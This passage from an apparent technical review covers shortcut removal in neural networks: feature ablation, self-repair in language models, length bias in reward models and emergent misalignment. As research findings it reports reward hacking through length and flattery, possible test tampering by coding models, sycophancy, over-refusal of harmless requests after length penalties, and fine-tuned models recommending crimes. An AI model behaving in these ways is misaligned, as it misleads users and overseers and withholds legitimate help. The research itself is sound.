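| No correction | 61.9 / 24.4 | 69.6 / 4.1 | 70.8 / 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 / 75.8 | 77.5 / 50.5 | 81.5 / 69.8 |
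| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |

The two methods were about equally accurate, but CircuitLasso was much faster. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features.

On the Gemma models, neither method did well until the researchers retrained the classifier. Accuracy then rose to about the level of a classifier trained on balanced data, so the information about profession must have survived the ablation. The old classifier's weights were a poor fit for what remained. Retraining didn't restore the reliance on gender in these models either, as gender accuracy stayed between 50.5% and 52.8%.

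It is less clear what those last figures measure. Yin and colleagues describe them as measuring how well gender can be predicted from the classifier's representation. If so, almost no gender information was left. But their Pythia figures for SHIFT match those of Marks and colleagues, who compared the classifier's answers with people's gender. If the Gemma figures were calculated the same way, they show only that the classifier had stopped using gender.

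This extends the retraining result to a model more than 100 times the size of Pythia-70M, but the dataset is the same easy one and the language model is again frozen. The concept bottleneck performs strongly on Gemma-2-9B without an SAE, which is another sign that the task is easy.

The best way to choose features may also depend on the bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to remove demographic stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without damaging its ability to recognise demographic information. Switching off SAE features chosen by their estimated effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model still recognised names as well as before. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation worked better.

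### A single feature in an image classifier

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same idea to a vision transformer, an image classifier with an architecture similar to a language model's. The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. For each class, they traced the features that contributed to the network's answer on one image and looked for a spurious one. For "freight car", the main features were graffiti, containers and wheels, so they switched off the graffiti feature.

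They then tested how well the network's score for a class separated images of the real object from images that contained only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. Switching off one feature per class raised the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904 and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, which analyses all the training images in a class, reached an AUC of 0.917. Switching off a feature found in one image therefore gave about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

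The network was frozen, so it couldn't learn a replacement for graffiti. The test also covered only the shortcut the researchers had removed. If the network also relied on railway tracks, for example, it might still misclassify a photograph of empty tracks.

### Cues that a network reads from absence

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. This can overlook neurons that respond when a concept is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input makes the neuron less active.

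Such a neuron needs a negative connection from something that detects the concept, and a source of positive input that keeps it active the rest of the time. For instance, suppose a neuron's activation is

$$z = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is 1 if an image contains a coloured patch and 0 otherwise. The neuron is active only on images without a patch. A map of which pixels activated it can't highlight the patch, because on those images there is no patch to highlight.

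Hesse and colleagues found that this is common in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer of a ResNet-50, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted in a small piece of an image that strongly suppressed it. Average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.03, but only to 0.16 when they pasted in a random piece. The effect was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels.

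The effect on the network's answers was smaller. Pasting in pieces that suppressed the most important channel changed 84% of correct predictions, compared with 8% for random pieces, but some of the pieces also contained evidence for another class. When the researchers prevented any neuron from becoming more active, the suppressing pieces changed 8.2% of correct predictions and the random pieces changed 3.5%.

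### The patch on skin-lesion images

Hesse and colleagues then tested whether a network could keep using a shortcut in this form after an attempt to remove it. They used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC collection, in which coloured patches often appear beside benign lesions. To control the shortcut exactly, they added an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones.

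The network had an output for each diagnosis and predicted the diagnosis with the higher one. A patch could therefore make it predict "benign" either by raising the benign output or by lowering the malignant one.

A standard way to discourage a shortcut is to estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output for the correct label, and to penalise contributions from the area of the shortcut. Only benign images had patches, so this penalty applied only to the benign output:

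$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 2\lambda\,a_{\text{benign}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual training loss, $a_{\text{benign}}$ is the average size of the patch pixels' contributions to the benign output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this formula stops the patch from lowering the malignant output. The fix is to penalise both:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(a_{\text{benign}} + a_{\text{malignant}})$$

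The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The first two columns follow the training pattern and the next two reverse it.

| Training | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 99 | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty on the benign output | 96 | 88 | 66 | 17 |
| Penalty on both outputs | 91 | 88 | 74 | 43 |
| No patches in training | not reported | 77 | 84 | not reported |

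With the standard penalty, the network was 77% accurate on images without patches, close to the 81% of a network that had never trained on patches. But adding a patch to malignant images lowered accuracy from 88% to 17%. The network still treated the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. Testing only on images without patches could have suggested that the shortcut was almost gone.

This cue, the absence of a patch, was probably not new, because the network trained without a penalty had also misclassified every malignant lesion with a patch. On malignant images with patches, the patch's share of the pixel contributions fell from 47% without a penalty to 13% with the standard one, which suggests that the penalty reduced the network's reliance on the patch without eliminating it. The presence and absence of a patch carry the same information, and the standard penalty covered only one of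 the two ways the network used it.

Penalising both outputs raised accuracy on images without patches to 81%, but a patch still lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last column). Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty successfully removed the bias is therefore too strong. Part of the drop might occur in any network that had never seen a malignant lesion with a patch. They didn't report how the network trained without patches did on such images, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from remaining bias. The double penalty also roughly doubled the computation needed for training, and they chose its strength using unbiased data, which may not be available in practice.

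Hesse and colleagues also tried a weaker shortcut, which appeared in only half of the training images. Tests without patches then didn't reveal the problem, as accuracy was 82% without a penalty and 83% with either one. On images that reversed the training pattern, accuracy was 41% with no penalty, 46% with the standard penalty and 64% with both outputs penalised. The extra penalty made less difference for a vision transformer trained on the original version of the task, where the corresponding figures were 16%, 56% and 60%.

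SHIFT could also miss information carried by a feature's inactivity, because a person who looks only at the text on which a feature is most active might not notice that it switches off whenever the word "she" appears. Setting a patch-detecting feature to zero could cause another problem. Zero is the value the feature has on an image without a patch, so a later neuron that encodes absence would respond as if every image were patch-free. The network could no longer use that feature to tell images with patches from those without, but all its predictions would shift towards "malignant". Refitting the final classifier could correct this shift, which might partly explain why the Gemma classifiers needed retraining.

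## Self-repair after part of a language model is ablated

Switching off a feature changes the input to every later part of a network. In language models, the later parts often make up for some of the loss without retraining. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Direct and total effects

A language model predicts the next word by passing text through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's position separately. The attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head and each feed-forward part adds its output to a running total. After the last layer, the model rescales this total and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word.

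A component's direct effect is how much removing its output would change a logit if all other components' outputs kept their original values. Its total effect is the change when later components run normally and can respond to the removal.

We would expect the total effect to be larger than the direct effect, because ablation also removes information that later components use. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and a later layer uses the head's output to add another 0.3. The head's direct effect is 0.5 and its total effect is 0.8.

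### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. They studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated an attention layer by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

"The Hydra Effect", named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, gives an example of self-repair. When attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more to the logit of the model's original answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. The late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less.

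McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer in turn on all the prompts. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. On average, the compensation was partial for every attention layer after the 13th of 32. Attention layers accounted for more of it after ablations of early layers, while feed-forward layers accounted for nearly all of it after ablations at layer 23.

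McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model's weights also stayed frozen during the experiment. Researchers who had seen a similar effect in an older model, GPT-2 Small, suspected that dropout caused it.

### Where the compensation comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models and used general text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

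$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right word's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this comes from the final rescaling, which divides the running total by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change is

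$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the words where that effect is largest. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

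Rescaling does much less to preserve the right answer's lead over another answer, because it scales up both logits. If the other answer's logit started at 12, the lead would fall from 3 to 2.5 without rescaling and to 2.55 with it.

Self-repair also occurs when later components stop counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons responded on different prompts.

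Attention can also compensate by shifting weight from a blocked word to others, because each head spreads a fixed total weight over the words it reads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three words with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Blocking the first word moves all the weight to the second, which leaves the output at 1. The output changes only if both words are blocked.

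Finally, some heads act as backups for others. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined contribution of eight backup heads had risen from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held these backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by another 0.57.

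Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first one to do it produces a signal that keeps the others from doing it too. The backup heads do copy names in other contexts, which supports this. They had the impression that induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, have no such backup. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a model's five main induction heads removed only 3.6% to 63.7% of its benefit from seeing a sequence twice, depending on the model. The remaining benefit might come from ordinary redundancy rather than self-repair, with other induction heads doing the same work all along.

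### Does one rule explain it?

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation because it varied so much from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated attention head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a simple rule. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the model's preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, the researchers varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (unchanged) through 0 (no information about the answer) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). The contribution of a later component to the right answer was roughly

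$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the ordinary model and 0.2 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but an ordinary ablation would make it appear to switch from opposing the answer to supporting it.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, perhaps partly because they measured the lead of one answer over another. They point out that ordinary ablations change the signal by a different amount on each prompt, which could account for some of the noise.

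However, the 81 components may not be typical, because their outputs clearly favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". The rule also held for only seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that the researchers could test on the name task.

Other work supports the idea that the opposition exists before any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added. The reversal happens while the model runs normally and grows with the previous layer's output.

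### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. In each, they ablated enough name-copying heads that the right name's lead should have fallen by about 0.8, then measured the actual loss. A negative loss means the lead grew.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Actual loss | Loss with backup heads held at their original outputs |
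|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The three smallest models made up for the whole loss, while the two largest made up for about a third of it. The larger models recovered less partly because they had less suppression that could be reduced. Heads that suppress the leading name normally subtracted 1.1 from its lead in the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest. Backup heads still mattered in the largest model, where holding them fixed raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88.

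Self-repair may not always be weak in large models. The 7-billion-parameter model in the Hydra study restored about 70% at its middle layers, although that study removed whole layers, used a different task and measured a single logit. Still, a patch tested on a small model could have a quite different effect on a larger one.

### The same cue through another component

Self-repair and substitution can both keep a model's answers the same after an ablation, but self-repair doesn't require a new cue. Suppose someone switches off one of a bird classifier's water detectors. If another water detector makes up for it, the classifier still relies on the background. Substitution would mean that the classifier relies more on a different cue, such as a watermark. An edit test would tell the two apart, because the watermark's influence would grow only with substitution. In the name-copying experiments,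 the backup heads copied the same name from the same sentence.

The boundary is less clear for the attention mechanism that Edin and colleagues describe. If the two positions with equal values held different words, such as "she" and "née", blocking one would shift the head's weight to a different cue for the same concept. This would be a form of substitution without training, but their example doesn't test for it.

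A third possibility is that the model relearns what was removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), researchers deleted the neurons that mattered most for recognising names of people, places and organisations, then retrained the models. After two passes through the data, one model's F1 score was within 0.022 of its original value. The deleted concepts had reappeared in the remaining neurons, mostly in earlier layers. The model was using the removed concept again, but it had needed retraining to do so.

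### What an ablation test can miss

A small total effect has two very different explanations, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Let $u$ be a cue in the input, let $x$ be a component that copies it, and let the output be

$$y = x + f$$

where $f$ is a later component's response. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first, and the output is 0 whatever the cue. If $f$ is 0 while $x$ works normally but equals $u$ when someone ablates $x$, the output is always $u$. Ablating $x$ has no effect in either case. But the first model never used the cue to choose its output, whereas the second depends on it completely and continues to do so after the ablation.

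When a backup takes over for an ablated component, the total effect is small even though the heuristic is still working, so ablation understates the component's importance. But if a later component normally cancels most of the ablated component's contribution, the small total effect accurately measures the ablated component's influence on the answer, and the direct effect is misleading.

Self-repair matters for methods that use ablation effects to decide which features a person should inspect. A feature could score too low to be inspected if other parts of the model compensate well when it is ablated. Rushing and Nanda think the problem is limited for methods that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair will mostly affect borderline cases. SHIFT's success at removing gender from the biographies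 task also shows that self-repair doesn't always stop a patch from working.

There is less evidence about self-repair among SAE features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that switching off 15 GPT-2 features that responded to particular names reduced the average lead of the right name only from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. But this doesn't show that other features became more active, since they may have carried the same information from the start. An SAE can also split one concept among several features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how a colour direction can be split into features that each respond to colour only in certain contexts, so switching off one would leave the others working.

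The evidence on unwanted behaviour is also inconclusive. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identifies 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that it links to both lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Ablating these heads changed the rate of sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that redundant pathways compensated for the loss, but the confidence interval ran from −10 to +17 points, so the test could easily have missed a substantial effect.

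One way to look for backups is to ablate the known components and then test the others again. Gong and colleagues rank each remaining head by how much more its ablation matters after the main heads are ablated. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking identified the known backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. As with redundant shortcuts, the backups were hard to find while the main heads were working. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

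## Correcting reward models for length

Chatbots can also learn shortcuts from a reward model, a second network that scores their answers during training. The best-documented shortcut in reward models is giving higher scores to longer answers.

### How a reward model learns to prefer length

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one people preferred. The network gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training minimises

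$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

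The second term penalises the model, $\pi$, for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran this process on three datasets. The preferences came from human judges for general questions, upvotes for technical questions, and an automatic procedure for conversations. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

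| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when length was the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

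To calculate the third row, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. For the last row, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. The formula did about as well as the learned reward, although the judges were language models, which may themselves favour longer answers.

People in these datasets preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, so the reward models had exaggerated a weak pattern. Length is also partly legitimate evidence of quality, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

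Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On general questions, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On conversations, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. They didn't measure other traits such as jargon or flattery, so we can't tell whether the model relied on those more.

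### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction leaves the reward model alone and subtracts a fixed amount per token. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a curve instead. For each answer, the method takes a set fraction of the answers closest to it in length, fits a straight line relating their rewards to their lengths, and reads off the line's value at that answer's own length. It then refits the lines several times, giving less weight to outliers. The corrected reward is

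$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat r\big(L(y)\big)$$

where $L(y)$ is the answer's length and $\hat r$ is the fitted curve. If an answer scores 5 and the curve gives 4 for answers of that length, the corrected score is 1. This assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. If longer answers really are better on average, the method subtracts that too.

### Separating a length score from a quality score

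*ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. Their sum has to predict people's preferences:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)$$

A second loss pushes length out of the first output and into the other:

$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a correlation of 1 with length. Developers then discard $r^L$ and train the language model on $r^Q$.

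The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. At any given length, language models trained on the quality score also tended to beat those trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a length penalty. But the evaluation compared only win scores and lengths, so it doesn't show whether the method shifted reliance to other traits. The losses don't discourage such a shift either. If people slightly prefer a confident tone, and tone is unrelated to length, $r^Q$ can lower the first loss by using tone without raising the second.

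### Training on rewritten answers

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five traits: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. To measure how much reward models rely on a trait, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in that trait. The researchers tested four reward models on 100 such pairs per trait and asked people to judge the same pairs. On average, the presence of a trait correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

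Their correction adds new comparisons to the training data. It starts from a pair in which neither answer has the trait, and adds the trait to the answer people rejected. The reward model then trains to prefer the original winner, which under the usual loss means minimising

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,\tilde y_l)\big)$$

where $\tilde y_l$ is the rewritten loser. Unlike the test pairs, these two answers also differ in quality. A reward model could therefore fit the new comparisons partly by relying more on whatever else made $y_w$ the winner, which might be its accuracy or another proxy.

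The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the reward models chose the version with the trait. For the last column, Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected length, jargon and vagueness together.

| Trait | Corrected alone | Three corrected together |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15 | −15 |
| Jargon | −26 | about −24 |
| Vagueness | −30 | about −22 |
| Lists | −10 | not reported |
| Flattery | −8 | not reported |

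The changes for lists and flattery were not statistically significant. Before the correction, the reward models had not favoured either trait more than people did, and their disagreement with people rose slightly afterwards.

The joint correction is encouraging because it reduced reliance on all three traits at once, with only 500 new pairs for each. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected a single trait, they reported results only for that trait and for general accuracy. We can't tell from these results whether penalising length made the reward models rely more on jargon, or whether the joint correction made them rely more on lists.

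### Reward models that developers have already corrected

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best available. Developers had curated the training data of several newer ones to remove the preference for length. On school mathematics questions, some of these models were instead biased against length, and picked a correct answer over a wrong one less often when the correct answer was wordy.

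The reward models still relied on other shortcuts. They were on average 22.6% less accurate when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", and they also favoured flattery. Fein and colleagues had no versions of the models from before the length curation, so they couldn't tell whether the curation had strengthened these preferences.

Their own fix averages the model's internal representations of wordy correct answers and of concise ones, takes the difference between the two averages as a length direction, and projects it out, much like one round of INLP. This reduced the biases about length, hedging and answer position. It worked less well on flattery and on a preference for the style of particular language models, possibly because these don't lie along a single direction.

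### What changes when a language model optimises the reward

A classifier's test images stay the same whatever the classifier learns. A language model writes the answers that the reward model scores, so training can seek out kinds of answers that were rare in any test set. With the objective above, the best possible language model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

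Training against a reward model makes each of the starting model's answers more or less likely according to its reward. Any trait that tends to accompany a rewarded one in those answers becomes more common too.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work out what this means for a simple case with normally distributed traits. Suppose the reward adds up length, confident tone and correctness with a weight of 1 each, and only correctness matters. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because unsure answers ramble, and +0.5 with correctness. If $\beta$ is 1, training shifts the average of each trait by these numbers of standard deviations:

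| Reward | Length | Confident tone | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Length removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correction stops answers from getting longer, but makes them more confident and less often correct than training on the original reward does. The reward's weight on confidence is 1 in both rows. Confidence rises because the pressure for length had been holding it down. This is closer to lost support than to substitution in a classifier.

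Lamparth and colleagues call such outcomes "reward bias substitution". The term covers any change in another spurious trait, in either direction, as long as true quality doesn't improve. In one case they use in a proof, the other trait becomes less common.

The same correction can also succeed. If length were unrelated to confidence and had a correlation of −0.5 with correctness, correcting for length would raise correctness by 0.5 and leave confidence unchanged. The outcome depends on correlations in the language model's answers, which the reward model's test scores don't reflect. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can succeed with one language model and do harm with another, even when the corrected reward model's scores on a fixed test set are identical. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

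### A correction that passes its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested the fitted-curve method on five reward models. They had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This is a simple form of optimisation that needs no training.

The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But the choice is always between answers to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics questions it rose from 0.076 to 0.096. When a curve is fitted across prompts, differences between questions can look like an effect of length. For instance, if some questions call for long answers that also score well, the curve will penalise long answers too heavily on every other question.

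The selected answers beat those chosen by the uncorrected reward model slightly more than half the time for two reward models and slightly less than half the time for two others, with no clear difference for the fifth. On mathematics, the share of correct answers among one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projecting out a length direction worked better, moving the correlation within prompts towards zero for all five reward models on general prompts and improving the selected answers for four of them. Neither test measured confidence or flattery in the selected answers, so a lower win rate could reflect either a new proxy or overcorrection.

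### A length penalty during training

The most direct evidence comes from a training experiment by the same group. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a fixed reward model with a length penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{L(y)}{100}$$

They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They did four 600-step runs at each of three values of $\lambda$.

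| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
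| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest penalty, the model wrote shorter answers, claimed more confidence and was wrong more often. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. Measured sycophancy did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, but their figures support a weaker claim. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of this came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Damage to the core ability could therefore explain most of the wider gap. The reward model was frozen, so its preference for confident answers couldn't have grown, and the researchers didn't test whether that preference caused the change.

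The effect also depends on the strength of the penalty. Unpenalised training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and $\lambda=4$ was enough to cancel that increase. Confidence and accuracy changed little at that setting, and the changes were within the noise of four runs. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

The experiment also doesn't show how the trade developed over time, because the researchers logged length at every step but measured the other traits only at the end. They describe an earlier study by Miao and colleagues that followed a length-penalised model through training. The model's win rate still declined late in the run, and it had begun to refuse harmless requests out of excessive caution. The study gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare their frequency with an unpenalised model's.

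Another group audited the reward model from the GRPO experiment and found many other proxies. Of 17 candidate traits, the reward model rewarded 10 that a stronger language model disfavored, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation attributed to a named official.

It's hard to predict which of these a length correction will encourage. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, which suggests penalising length could increase flattery. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which training a model to exploit either length or flattery increased both, which suggests penalising length could reduce flattery. In their own experiment, sycophancy didn't clearly rise or fall.

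### Broader corrections and ensembles

One response is to combine the scores of several reward models, so that an answer has to score well with all or most of them. This cancels mistakes specific to one model but not shared ones, and reward models trained on the same human preferences tend to share many. In an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues that Lamparth and colleagues review, a judge rated answers chosen by an ensemble significantly better than those chosen by a single reward model, but the ensemble still favoured longer summaries.

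Another response is to correct more traits at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers five style biases, including length and the number of paragraphs. CROME, another 2026 method, generates extra training pairs from a language model's account of what makes an answer good, so it doesn't need a list of shortcuts. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it raised a length-adjusted win rate from 52.4% to 59.9%. Answers became slightly shorter, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 0.7 percentage points. This is some of the better evidence that a broad correction can improve quality with little side effect, but it doesn't cover confidence or flattery.

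Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies of corrections to reward models and related training methods. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. Another 12 reported better answers after optimisation, but none of the 30 measured enough other traits to rule out a shift to a different proxy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different language models against any corrected reward and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the answers, though these measurements could still miss a shift to some other trait.

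## Removing unwanted concepts while a language model is fine-tuned

Developers can also restrict which internal features a language model can use during fine-tuning, without changing the data or the reward. The aim is to keep the model from learning a misaligned heuristic, a shortcut that earns reward in training but departs from what the developers want. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to tamper with them.

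### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Most of the experiments concern a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples produces broadly bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

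Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code can't be the only cause.

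One explanation resembles shortcut learning. A model can fit examples of bad financial advice by learning to give bad advice about money, or by learning to act like a reckless or malicious person in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite research by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that the general solution is easier to learn because it needs smaller changes to the weights and is more stable.

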